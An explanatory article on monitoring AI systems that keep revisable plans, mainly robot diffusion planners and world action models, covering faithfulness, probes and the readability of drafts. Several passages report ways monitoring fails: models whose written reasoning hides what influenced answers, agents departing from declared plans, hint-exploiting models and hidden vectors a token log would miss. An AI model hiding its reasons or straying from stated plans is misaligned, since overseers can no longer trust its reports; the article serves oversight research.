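# Overseeing AI systems that keep an explicit, revisable plan of future actions

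## What a stored plan is and what an overseer can hope to learn from it

Some AI systems produce and store a plan, which is a sequence of intended future actions. They carry out the beginning and revise the rest as new observations come in. Many robot arms work this way. So do some language agents, programs in which a language model operates software tools and writes itself a list of steps before it starts. Some systems also store the observation they expect after each action, such as a few frames of predicted video. These expected observations are the plan's imagined future.

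A stored plan can help an overseer because it describes actions the system has not yet taken. A person or a monitoring program can read it while there is still time to step in. How much this helps varies a good deal from one system to another.

### One planning cycle

The owner of a household robot tells it to put a mug on a shelf. Each of the robot's actions is a short list of numbers. *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) uses seven per action for a robot arm: three for the position of the hand, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing the gripper. The robot looks at the scene, produces eight actions, executes the first two, then looks again and produces eight new ones. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. The horizon is the number of future steps the plan covers, and the steps covered move forward each time the robot replans.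 *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) describes the same cycle as the standard mechanism for policies that predict actions in blocks.

With plans replacing one another so quickly, it helps to have a notation that keeps them apart. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, write $a_{t+i|t}$ for the action due at time $t+i$ in the plan made at time $t$. The plan covers $h$ steps and the robot executes the first $k$. For the mug robot $h$ is 8 and $k$ is 2, so two successive plans line up like this:

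| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan made at 0 | $a_{0\|0}$ | $a_{1\|0}$ | $a_{2\|0}$ | $a_{3\|0}$ | $a_{4\|0}$ | $a_{5\|0}$ | $a_{6\|0}$ | $a_{7\|0}$ | | |
| Plan made at 2 | | | $a_{2\|2}$ | $a_{3\|2}$ | $a_{4\|2}$ | $a_{5\|2}$ | $a_{6\|2}$ | $a_{7\|2}$ | $a_{8\|2}$ | $a_{9\|2}$ |

Both plans cover the $h-k = 6$ steps from step 2 to step 7. The difference between the two plans over those steps is the plan revision. If $a_{5|0}$ takes the hand to the left of the sugar bowl and $a_{5|2}$ takes it to the right, the robot has revised its route.

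Predicted observations take the same notation with a hat, so $\hat{o}_{t+i|t}$ is the camera image predicted for time $t+i$ in the plan made at time $t$. They matter most for world action models, which are robot models trained to predict future observations together with the accompanying actions. In their tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026), Zhang, Zeng and Zhang pair the actions for steps $t$ to $t+h-1$ with the observations for steps $t+1$ to $t+h$. The observations run one step later because each image shows the result of the previous action.

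The choice of $k$ is a compromise. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu et al., 2023) discusses an arm that has to push a block and can go around it on either side. If the policy chose every action independently, it might switch between routes from one action to the next, and the arm would jitter. Committing to a few steps avoids this, but committing to many makes the robot slow to react. *When to Trust Imagination* (2026) describes a common scheme in which the robot replans only after finishing every action in the block. In that case $k$ equals $h$, so successive plans have no steps in common and an overseer has no revision to look at.

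Even where plans overlap, the robot may discard the six leftover actions. A plan is persistent only if the system carries it over and revises it. Chi and colleagues also allow for this, by starting the next round of planning from the previous sequence.

### How a plan comes out of noise

Chi and colleagues' system is a diffusion planner, a model that produces a whole plan at once by removing noise from it in repeated passes. To train one, engineers take recorded sequences of actions, usually from human demonstrations, add random noise to them, and train a network to estimate the noise. At run time, the program fills all eight slots of the plan with random numbers. The network takes those numbers and the current camera images and estimates how much of the plan is noise, and the program subtracts some of that estimate. After several passes, the numbers describe a motion that the arm can carry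 out. In Chi and colleagues' tests on a real robot, ten passes took a tenth of a second.

A diffusion planner forms all the steps of a plan together. Ubukata, Li and Tei (2024) single this out in their survey, *Diffusion Model for Planning*, as a feature of Diffuser, the 2022 system that began this line of work. The planner has a rough version of the eighth action as soon as it has one of the first, unlike a language model writing a to-do list, which settles the first item before it gets to the last. Each pass therefore leaves an unfinished draft of the entire plan.

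The random start also partly determines which of several good routes the planner settles on, so the same planner in the same kitchen can go left of the sugar bowl on one draw and right on the next. Anyone comparing two successive plans can therefore find differences even when neither the room nor the goal has changed.

### Explicit planning, hidden planning and none

Some capable systems have no plan to read. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) sorts agents into three classes. It defines planning as trying out actions in a simulator or a world model (a learned approximation of the environment) before choosing one. Explicit planners do this by design. The paper's main example is MuZero, which searches through simulated futures and picks the move that its search visited most. Implicit planners have no world model or planning algorithm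 but still behave as if they planned. For example, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, does better when it gets more computation. Non-planning agents show no such behaviour and tend to do badly on puzzles of this kind.

The DRC's plan is hidden in its internal activations, so an overseer would have to recover it from there. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes, small classifiers that detect a concept in a network's activations, and found that these agents refine a plan over successive internal steps. Editing the activations along the directions the probes found changed the agents' behaviour far more reliably than random edits did. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) then reverse-engineered much of the planning mechanism. A hidden plan can therefore be recovered, at least in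 this case, but recovering it took repeated research on one architecture playing one game.

The mug robot does not fit the scheme neatly. If it runs on a diffusion policy like Chi and colleagues', it stores eight future actions without having simulated anything. For oversight, it matters most whether there is a sequence of intended actions to read. The robot has one, so it counts as an explicit planner. A language agent may or may not be an explicit planner. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes purely reactive agents, which pick each action from the latest feedback with no explicit plan, and agents that declare a plan but may then depart from it.

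An explicit plan also doesn't rule out a hidden one. A network can write down a list of steps while its activations determine its actions in a way the list doesn't describe.

### Three questions about a plan

An overseer who can read a system's plan wants to know whether the plan makes the system's behaviour possible to monitor, whether it accurately reflects what the system later does, and whether revisions to it would reveal goal drift. Goal drift occurs when the objective a system pursues gradually departs from the one it was assigned.

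Monitorability is how well an observer can infer a stated property of a system's behaviour from what the system exposes. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition, taken from earlier research on chains of thought, the reasoning that language models write out before they answer. The paper distinguishes properties of the outcome (will the mug end up on the shelf?), properties of the process (will the arm pass over the stove on the way?) and influences (is the robot taking the long way round because of the cat?). A plan is monitorable only for a given property. An observer may be able to tell from eight hand positions whether the arm will pass over the stove, but learn nothing about whether the cat affected the route.

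A plan that the system really uses may still not reveal what matters. Bürger and colleagues gave language models medical cases so hard that the models had almost no chance of reaching the diagnosis without writing out their reasoning, so the models were relying on what they wrote. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and the written reasoning almost never mentioned it. These experiments tested text, not robot plans, but a list of actions seems no more likely to show what influenced it.

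Faithfulness covers two properties. Predictive faithfulness is the degree to which the plan matches what the system later does. In receding-horizon control, the first $k$ actions match almost by definition because the robot executes them unchanged. The other six are a better test, since the next round of planning can overturn them. If the plan includes an imagined future, an overseer can also check how closely the predicted observations match the real ones after the robot executes the predicted actions, as *Is the Future Compatible?* (2026) does.

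A match can also tell the owner very little, as when the owner asks for the mug on the shelf and the plan shows the hand moving towards the mug. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its measure of language models' explanations of their own answers. A second model predicts how the first will answer a related question, once without the explanation and once with it, and the score is the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. Across 18 models, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A plan should likewise be credited only for what it adds to a good guess from the scene and the instruction.

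Causal faithfulness is the degree to which the actions depend on the plan, so that changing the plan changes them. Watching the system, however long, cannot establish this. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (Wang, Alazali and Zhong, 2026) shows why, using small networks that do arithmetic in written steps, such as 3 × 4 − 5, then 12 − 5, then 7. A network that writes all of this correctly may have got the 7 from the middle step or computed it directly from the first expression, and the transcript is the same either way. The researchers replaced the 12 with another number and checked whether the answer changed. Networks trained on clean examples used the middle step, while those trained on examples with enough errors skipped it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) draws the same conclusion for chains of thought generally, that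 only an intervention can show that a model needs what it has written.

The robot model G0.5 writes plans that have high predictive faithfulness but low causal faithfulness. It writes a line such as "reach for the door handle with the right gripper" before it produces the motion. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (Palnitkar and Kurdydyk, 2026) tested the model on 75 scenes where the instruction named one hand. The model produced a clear reach in 35 of them, always with the hand in the instruction, so a written plan that repeats the instruction predicts the reach very well. The researchers then edited the model's internal representations of "left" and "right". The edit flipped the hand in 88% of the plans that named one, but it redirected none of the 35 reaches, although it stalled 31% of them. Changing the instruction itself redirected 29%. The model's recurrent memory, a running internal summary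 of what it has read, had the strongest effect. Forcing the written plan and the choice of arm to the other side made the other arm reach in only 9% of cases, but also swapping in the memory from a prompt naming the other hand raised this to 60%. The study covers one model, and its motions are decoded joint positions that no physical robot carried out.

Not all robot models behave like this. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) gave another model, DeepThinkVLA, a corrupted instruction along with the reasoning text it had written for the correct one. The text alone recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success rate. Whether a written plan steers the robot therefore needs to be tested for each model.

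Conversely, a plan can be causally faithful but a poor forecast. In a busy kitchen, the mug robot may take every movement directly from its current plan and still carry out little of its earlier plans, because people keep moving things.

Revisions to a plan are hard to interpret. Over six steps, a harmless detour around the sugar bowl may look the same as the first turn towards the wrong cupboard. A steady plan can also be wrong. Agia and colleagues point out that a policy can commit confidently to a wrong plan and put an object in the wrong place.

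### What a plan adds to a log of past actions, and where it stops

A log of past actions can show that a self-driving car ran a red light. Chung and colleagues use this case to argue for predicting a system's actions, because an overseer who foresees the violation can prevent it.

An overseer gets more warning by trusting an earlier plan, but the robot has more chances to revise that plan before acting on it. Suppose the mug robot is going to knock over a glass at step 5. The plan made at time 0 may already contain the movement, which gives five steps of warning, but the robot will replan twice before then and may well correct it. The plan made at time 2 gives three steps of warning. The plan made at time 4 gives only one, but it is final, because the robot executes steps 4 and 5 from it without looking again. An overseer who steps in at time 0 will sometimes stop a robot that was about to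 fix its own mistake. Chung and colleagues warn that such false alarms can lead to shutting down an agent that would have done nothing wrong. If the robot takes ten steps a second, even five steps of warning last only half a second, so the overseer at this level has to be a program.

An overseer also gets warning only of the actions in the plan. If the whole job takes forty steps, the first plan covers the reach towards the mug and perhaps the grasp, but not the move to the shelf. A robot that was going to drop the mug in the bin would plan much the same eight actions. Planning further ahead may not help much, because predictions get worse the further ahead they reach. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) tested a world model on robot tasks that take 16 to 53 control steps. With five-step predictions, the model could reliably rank an expert's actions above random ones only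 five to ten steps ahead.

A plan is also limited to what the model represents. Chung and colleagues painted a random empty tile blue in each Sokoban level and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. Access to the hidden activations of the DRC and of a non-planning agent did not improve the prediction, probably because the colour did not affect reward and so the agents had not learned to track it. The explicit planners' plans helped, but the researchers had trained those agents' world models to reproduce the whole picture, including the parts that did not affect reward. When they shrank the world model, the blue tile disappeared from its predicted images.

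Chi and colleagues' planner runs faster because it leaves predicted observations out of its plans. If the mug robot planned this way, its plan would contain hand positions and gripper commands, but no objects such as a glass. To see that the fifth position runs through a glass, the overseer would need a separate source of information about where the glass is.

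## Find out which plan the system keeps and how it is revised

After two steps, the mug robot has six planned actions left. Its program may delete them, use them as a rough draft of the next plan, hold some of them nearly fixed, or keep them half-finished and continue working on them. The route may change only because of a new random draw if the program deletes them, or look steady only because the program holds them nearly fixed. An overseer therefore has to know the design to learn much from a revision. The planning loop shows what the program saves from one round to the next and where it draws random numbers.

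### Diffuser draws a new plan at every step

Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, introduced Diffuser, which stores its plan as an array with one column per time step. For the mug robot, the array would have eight columns:

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | $s_0$ | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ | $s_5$ | $s_6$ | $s_7$ |
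| Action | $a_0$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | $a_4$ | $a_5$ | $a_6$ | $a_7$ |

Each state is a list of numbers describing the robot and its surroundings, and might include the mug's position. Diffuser's plan therefore includes an imagined future, described in numbers rather than pictures.

One round of planning goes like this:

1. The program observes the current state $s$ and fills the whole array with random numbers.
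2. The network estimates a slightly cleaner version of the array, $\mu$.
3. A second network, which the researchers trained to predict the total reward (the return) of a trajectory, supplies a gradient $\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu)$. This is the direction in which to change each number to raise the predicted return. The program shifts the array that way and adds a little noise, drawing the next version from $\mathcal{N}(\mu+\alpha\Sigma\nabla\mathcal{J}(\mu),\,\Sigma)$. Here $\Sigma$ is the amount of noise at that pass and $\alpha$ the strength of the steering.
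4. The program overwrites the first state in the array with $s$, so that the plan starts where the robot really is.
5. After repeating steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone, the robot executes the first action, and the program goes back to step 1.

Step 1 is inside the loop, so nothing in the old plan's array carries over to the new one. Successive plans resemble each other only because the same networks produced them from similar states.

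Not every Diffuser run works this way. In their maze experiments, Janner and colleagues drew one plan and executed it to the end, so there was no revision to study. They also tried a warm start, in which the program adds some noise to the previous plan and then removes it. On a simulated walking task, this needed only a tenth of the usual passes and reduced performance only slightly. You can't tell whether a robot's plan persists just from knowing that it uses Diffuser.

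The array also doesn't always show what the robot is pursuing. The return estimate steers the plan from outside the array, and replacing it changes the task. Janner and colleagues used a single trained network for three block-stacking tasks and changed only the steering. In the mazes, the program fixed the first state to the present one and the last to the goal, so a reader could find the goal in the final column. An overseer should save a record of the return estimate alongside each plan it steers.

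Diffusion policies like Chi and colleagues' usually replan as well, and Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Responsive Noise-Relaying Diffusion Policy*, measured how much this can lower the success rate. They trained such a policy to stack cubes in simulation, using 1,000 demonstrations that included several ways of doing the task. It succeeded 96% of the time when it executed eight actions from each plan, but only 78% when it replanned after every action. They then trained it on 500 demonstrations from an agent that always did the task in much the same way. This time, replanning after every action did not lower the success rate, which was 62%, compared with 55% when the policy executed eight actions from each plan.

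Chen and colleagues offer the most likely explanation, which is that each redraw can produce a different route. This only matters if the training data contain more than one. But the two sets of demonstrations also differed in size and origin, and success rates are an indirect measure of how much plans change. Still, the mechanism is well known to engineers. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) describes the large jump that occurs when a robot switches between two valid continuations from one plan to the next.

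If the mug robot's plan switches from passing the sugar bowl on the left to passing it on the right, that is weak evidence of anything, because the switch may be due to chance. If there were only one sensible route through the kitchen and the plan departed from it, the change would be harder to attribute to chance.

### Repairing the old plan

*Adaptive Online Replanning with Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a planner that keeps its plan until the plan no longer looks feasible. The plan is a sequence of states, and a separate network works out the action that leads from the current state to the next planned one.

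To decide when to replan, the program first replaces the planned states that have come due with the states the robot actually reached. It then adds a little noise to the plan and measures how well the diffusion network can undo it. At each of several noise levels $i$, it compares two probability distributions over the slightly cleaner plan. One, $q_i$, uses knowledge of the plan before the noise. The other, $p_i$, is the network's own estimate from the noisy version alone. The score is the average gap:

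$$L=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i\,\|\,p_i)$$

$I$ is the set of noise levels, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Because the network learned from successful runs, a large gap suggests that the plan contains something successful runs don't, such as a step through a wall. Zhou and colleagues take a large gap to mean that the plan has a low likelihood.

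The test works only with light noise. In the mazes, where a full planning run takes 256 passes, the test clearly separated feasible from infeasible plans at noise level 15. At level 30 the two were hard to tell apart, and at level 60 infeasible steps no longer affected the score.

The program repairs its plan when a problem is moderate and makes a fresh one when it is severe. To repair a plan, it deletes the columns the robot has already executed, moves the rest forward and fills the end by repeating the last state. It then adds 80 levels of noise and removes them in 80 passes. A fresh plan starts from pure noise and takes all 256 passes. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that finds a door locked. If there is another door nearby, a repair adds a short detour and keeps the rest of the route. If that door is locked too, the program makes a fresh plan.

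The depth of the added noise limits how much a repair can change the plan. In one of the paper's examples, a plan still ran into a wall after a 40-pass repair but cleared it after an 80-pass repair. In another, both repairs failed and only a fresh plan worked. On the largest maze with changing goals, the average score was 160.9 with 40-pass repairs, 195.4 with 80 and 197.7 with 256, against about 130 for plain Diffuser. A repair that kept part of the old plan therefore gave most of the benefit of starting over. A big change is more informative to an overseer after a shallow repair than after a fresh start, so the log should record whether the system repaired the plan or started over.

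Replanning too often can lower returns. When Zhou and colleagues had Diffuser replan at fixed intervals in the large maze, returns rose as the interval was shortened from 250 steps to 100, then dropped as it was shortened from 100 to 1. When the agent replanned at every step, it kept changing course.

Zhou and colleagues found that the trigger missed some planning failures. It also measures only how closely a plan resembles successful runs, so a smooth, feasible route to the wrong cupboard would probably pass.

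Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, reuse the old plan for a different reason, which is that large robot models are slow. They quote a best time of 321 milliseconds for one model with seven billion parameters. At fifty actions a second, the new plan would arrive sixteen actions late. If the robot carries on with the old plan in the meantime, the new one may not follow on from it. In the paper's example, the old plan takes the arm above an obstacle and the new one takes it below. Averaging the two plans produces poor actions.

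Their method, real-time chunking, freezes the actions that the robot will execute before the new plan is ready. It draws the new plan from noise, but at each pass it pulls the overlapping actions towards their old values, with less force the further ahead they are. If planning takes $d$ steps, the weight on the action in position $i$ of the new plan (counting from 0) is

$$W_i=\begin{cases}1 & i<d\\[2pt] c_i\,\dfrac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1} & d\le i<h-k\\[2pt] 0 & i\ge h-k\end{cases}\qquad c_i=\frac{h-k-i}{h-k-d+1}$$

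For the mug robot, with $h=8$, $k=2$ and a delay of one step, the plan made at time 2 gets these weights:

| Time step | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull towards the old plan | 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The new plan will tend to agree with the old one at steps 2 and 3 because the program forces it to, so that agreement is only weak evidence that the planner would have chosen the same movement again. Agreement at steps 6 and 7 is stronger evidence, since almost nothing forces it.

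### Rolling buffers

Another family of planners never finishes the whole plan. Høeg, Du and Egeland (2024) point out in *Fast Policy Synthesis with Variable Noise Diffusion Models* that a robot needs a noise-free version of only the action it is about to execute. Their system, Streaming Diffusion Policy, keeps a buffer in which the next actions are nearly noise-free and the distant ones are still mostly noise. Each time the robot acts, the program removes the executed actions, adds pure noise at the far end and continues denoising the rest.

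Chen and colleagues' noise-relaying buffer does this one action at a time, which makes it easier to follow. Their buffers had between 4 and 84 slots, depending on the task, with one noise level per slot. Suppose the mug robot's buffer has four slots. The table shows the noise level of each planned action through two updates, where 0 is clean and 4 is pure noise.

| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 | Action 5 |
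|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer at time 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | | |
| After a pass using the image at time 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Robot executes action 0; program adds noise | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| After a pass using the image at time 1 | | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Robot executes action 1; program adds noise | | | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

Each pass of the network produces one finished action. The network refines action 3 from pure noise over four passes, each using a newer camera image, so an overseer could see four successive versions of it.

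Suppose the cat sits down in front of the shelf between the two images. Action 1 has only one pass left, which limits how much it can change. Action 4 is added after the cat sits down, so the new image shapes it from the start. In a buffer like this, distant actions can change freely, while near ones change little. New random numbers enter mainly at the far end, apart from any small noise the sampler adds at each pass, so they are unlikely to explain a sudden change in a nearly clean action. However, an overseer who opens the buffer can read only the next few actions.

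At time 0 there is no partly denoised plan to continue, so the buffer has to be set up separately. Chen and colleagues fill it with pure noise and run extra passes until the noise level rises in steps along the buffer. Høeg and colleagues start from zeros and add noise that increases with distance into the future. The first plans of a run therefore have a different history from later ones and would be a poor baseline for normal revision.

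Høeg and colleagues denoise blocks of actions instead of single actions. If there are $N$ noise levels and $m$ blocks, the blocks sit at levels $N/m$, $2N/m$ and so on up to $N$, and $N/m$ passes finish the first one. On a real robot, they used two blocks and sixteen denoising steps, so eight passes produced the next block. The robot pushed a T-shaped piece into place in 85% of 20 trials, against 50% with an ordinary diffusion policy. The ordinary policy tended to get stuck making small movements back and forth, which the researchers attributed to constant replanning. In simulation, the two policies scored about the same. The evidence that a persistent buffer steadies a robot is encouraging but rests on few trials.

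Within a block, the robot acts without taking a new image. On a simulated task in which a robot hand carries a ball to a target, Chen and colleagues' buffer succeeded 58.5% of the time, compared with 43.6% for Streaming Diffusion Policy and 42.2% for the ordinary diffusion policy. They attribute the buffer's higher success rate to its use of a new image before every action. They did not test whether the buffer preserves the variety of behaviour of an ordinary diffusion policy. A loss of variety could also make its plans look steadier.

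### Staircase Policy: one noise level for the whole buffer

*Staircase Policy* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a buffer whose parts sit at "staggered denoising stages". All parts have the same noise level, but the program makes a different number of passes before it reads each one out. It is therefore not a rolling buffer, though the quoted phrase suggests one.

In the standard setting, the buffer holds fifty actions in five groups of ten, and all fifty start as pure noise. The network supplies a direction $v$ in which to move the buffer $x$, and progress $\tau$ runs from 0 (noise) to 1 (finished). At each pass, the program estimates where the buffer would end up if it carried on in a straight line:

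$$\hat{A}=x+(1-\tau)\,v$$

After the first pass, the program cuts the first ten actions out of this estimate and the robot executes them. It then takes a new image, makes a second pass over the whole buffer and cuts out the second ten. The last ten actions have had five passes by the time the robot executes them.

Before each pass, the program also uses the newest image to predict the near future as a compressed set of image features. This prediction influences every action the robot has not yet executed. If the features observed after a group of actions differ from the prediction by more than a threshold, the program can drop the rest of the block and plan again.

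An overseer can read a complete draft at every boundary because the straight-line estimate covers all fifty actions, though the early drafts may be rough. The program also draws random numbers only once per block, so the overseer knows that any change between two drafts within a block must come from the new image or from further denoising. Drafts are not continuous from one block to the next, because the next buffer starts from pure noise.

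The design also delays some revisions. A large vision-language model reads the instruction and the first image, and the program reuses its output for the whole block. If the owner says "put it in the sink instead" after the first ten actions, the plan will not reflect this until the next block begins.

Refreshing the plan seems to help a good deal. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, an ordinary version of the model succeeded 95.2% of the time when it executed ten actions per plan and 82.4% when it executed fifty. Staircase Policy executed fifty and succeeded 97.7% of the time. With real objects moving on a turntable, Staircase Policy succeeded 44.2% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the ordinary version executing fifty actions per plan. Sun and colleagues also trained their model on the new schedule, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the refresh.

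### World action models: which comes first, the future or the action

Staircase Policy is a world action model, since it predicts a future and chooses actions with its help. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, sort such models into two kinds by how they connect the two. A joint-prediction model produces future observations and actions in one process. With $\ell$ for the instruction and $o_{\le t}$ for the images so far, it learns

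$$p(o_{t+1:t+h},\,a_{t:t+h-1}\mid o_{\le t},\ell)$$

An inverse-dynamics model predicts the future first and then infers the actions that would produce it:

$$p(o_{t+1:t+h}\mid o_{\le t},\ell)\;\cdot\;p(a_{t:t+h-1}\mid o_{\le t},\,o_{t+1:t+h})$$

For the mug task, a joint model would generate the video of the moving mug and the hand motions together. An inverse-dynamics model would first generate a video of the mug moving to the shelf, then work out which hand motions would produce the movement shown. *Is the Future Compatible?* uses the model Cosmos-Policy to represent joint prediction and LingBot-VA to represent inverse dynamics.

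The rules of probability allow any joint distribution to be written as the second product, so the equation alone does not show what the program computes first. For example, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) writes DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA, as video prediction times inverse dynamics, yet DreamZero is a single network trained to remove noise from video and actions together. Lu and colleagues list it under inverse dynamics, while *Is the Future Compatible?* calls it a hybrid. The two papers also disagree about Fast-WAM, which Lu and colleagues place closer to inverse dynamics and the other paper calls joint. An overseer should check whether the part of the model that produces actions has access to the predicted future, rather than rely on the label.

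If the model works in two stages, a revision appears in the video before it reaches the actions, so an overseer could compare the new video with the old one before the robot has new actions to execute. The second stage can still turn a good video into a bad motion. A joint model samples the video and actions together, so a revision changes both at once.

The plan is even easier to find in systems where a planner passes it to a separate executor. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) distinguishes these planners, which pass on subgoals, waypoints or trajectories, from models that fuse prediction with action. An overseer can save and read whatever the planner passes on.

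A system may keep its predicted future only briefly. DreamZero generates a block of video and actions about seven times a second. Once the robot has executed a block, the program replaces the predicted frames in the model's memory with the frames the camera recorded. Ye and colleagues do this to stop errors from building up, and the next prediction then continues from what actually happened. Anyone who wants to compare the predicted and recorded frames has to save the predictions before the program overwrites them. Some models may produce no predictions to save. *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026), for example, uses future prediction in training but can skip it when the robot runs.

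### Comparing the designs

The entries in the last column of the table were inferred from where each program draws its random numbers, not measured directly. An engineer can measure how much a particular robot's plans vary by sampling several from the same image and comparing them.

| Design | Stored plan | Predicted observations at run time | How revision happens | How much may be sampling noise |
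|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, standard loop | States and actions | Yes, as states | New plan from pure noise at each step | Potentially all of it, apart from the fixed first state |
| Ordinary diffusion policy | Actions | No | New plan from pure noise after the first $k$ actions | Potentially all of it |
| Adaptive online replanning | States, from which a network infers actions | Yes, as states | Repair by adding and removing some noise, or a fresh plan | Limited after a shallow repair; potentially all after a fresh plan |
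| Real-time chunking | Actions | No | New draw, which the program pulls towards the old plan | Little in the next few steps, more further ahead |
| Streaming Diffusion Policy | Blocks of actions at rising noise levels | No | More cleaning with each new image; new noise at the far end | Little in the next block, most in the newest |
| Noise-relaying buffer | Single actions at rising noise levels | No | The same, one action at a time | Little in the next action, most in the newest |
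| Staircase Policy | Fifty actions at one shared noise level | Yes, as compressed image features | New image and new predicted future after every ten actions | None from new draws within a block; potentially all between blocks |
| Joint-prediction world action model | Actions and future observations | Usually, though some models can skip them | Typically a new draw of both together | Potentially all of it, in both halves at once |
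| Inverse-dynamics world action model | Future observations and the actions inferred from them | Yes, if the model really works in two stages | Typically a new predicted future, then new actions | Potentially all of it, starting in the predicted future |

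## Read the plan, including its unfinished drafts

The mug robot's plan is a table of eight actions with seven numbers each, which a program can read directly. If the numbers are hand positions, the program can compare them with the stove's position. If they are changes in position, the program first has to add them up, starting from the hand's current position. A person would probably want the path drawn over the camera image.

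Predicted video is harder to read. World action models often store it as compressed arrays of numbers (latents) that a person can't interpret. To see the mug in the predicted future, the overseer has to run a decoder, a network that turns latents back into frames. The robot doesn't need the frames to act, so decoding adds computation each time the robot replans. A model that predicts only image features, as Staircase Policy does, may not come with a decoder.

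Training a probe on the latents takes less compute than decoding them. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared probing with decoding in small language models that reason in hidden states instead of words. They fine-tuned the models to exploit a hint that gave away the answer, then tested whether each monitor could tell if the hint had changed a particular answer. A probe on the model's activations at the answer was the most consistent monitor, whether the model reasoned in words or in hidden states. Monitors that read the hidden states after conversion to text matched the probe on maths problems but not on common-sense questions. If video latents behave similarly, engineers could use a probe to check for a danger they have labelled examples of, such as a hand near a flame. Decoded frames would still be useful, because a person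 might notice a danger in them that nobody had thought to label.

A language agent's written plan needs no decoding. With a diffusion planner, the overseer can also read the drafts between denoising passes. The finished plan is enough to tell where the robot will try to move its hand in the next two steps, because the program sends the plan's final numbers to the arm. Drafts may help show how the plan came about, such as whether it nearly included a route over the stove. In a rolling buffer, the overseer has only drafts of the distant actions to read.

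Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, examined such drafts closely, though in a language model and not a robot.

### How DiffusionGemma writes

DiffusionGemma is an open-weight model that Google DeepMind made by retraining a version of Gemma 4. Gemma 4 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, while DiffusionGemma works on a canvas of 256 tokens at once. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it makes at most 48 denoising passes over a canvas, and about 12 on average. A canvas develops like this:

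1. The program fills all 256 positions with random tokens.
2. The network reads the prompt and the whole canvas. For each position, it gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
3. The program draws a token for each position. It keeps the tokens where the network's prediction was most certain and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
4. The program also turns the probabilities at each position into a list of numbers, the self-conditioning vector, and gives these vectors to the network along with the canvas on the next pass.
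5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the predictions are confident and stop changing. The program then takes the most probable token at each position, adds the finished canvas to the prompt and starts a new one.

The program chooses again at every pass which tokens to keep, so a token that looked settled can disappear. *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) measured the order in which tokens settle and found that it was only partly left to right, with about 13 to 26 tokens settling at once. A log with one draft per pass therefore can't show which of those tokens came first.

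The self-conditioning vectors matter for oversight because a person can't read them directly. Each token $v$ in the vocabulary has an embedding $e_v$, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. If $p_i(v)$ is the probability of that token at position $i$, the vector for the position is

$$s_i=\sum_v p_i(v)\,e_v$$

If the model gives "cup" a probability of 60% and "mug" 40%, the canvas shows only one word, but the vector carries information about both and could in principle carry much more.

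### What carries over to action plans

The canvas is a draft of the text the model is about to produce. As in the mug robot's plan, all the positions form together, so later positions can influence earlier ones.

However, an early draft of a motion is harder to interpret. Suppose the planner could still go left or right of the sugar bowl. A text model can give each option its own probability, but a diffusion planner's network usually learns by minimising squared error, which leads it to estimate the average of all the plans that fit its noisy input. The average of left and right is a path straight through the bowl. A monitor that raised an alarm at this draft would be reacting to a plan the robot was never going to carry out.

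One advantage of action planners is that a complete log of their draft actions can capture everything passed from one pass to the next. An ordinary diffusion policy passes along only the noisy actions, while the camera images stay the same. DiffusionGemma also passes along vectors, which a log of the tokens alone would miss.

### How much computation happens between readable drafts

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a way to measure how much a model can compute without showing it. They break the model's computation into simple operations on one or two numbers, such as addition. Depth increases only when one operation needs the result of another, so operations that can run in parallel add none. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because a program can add them in four pairs, then add the results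 in two pairs, then add the last two.

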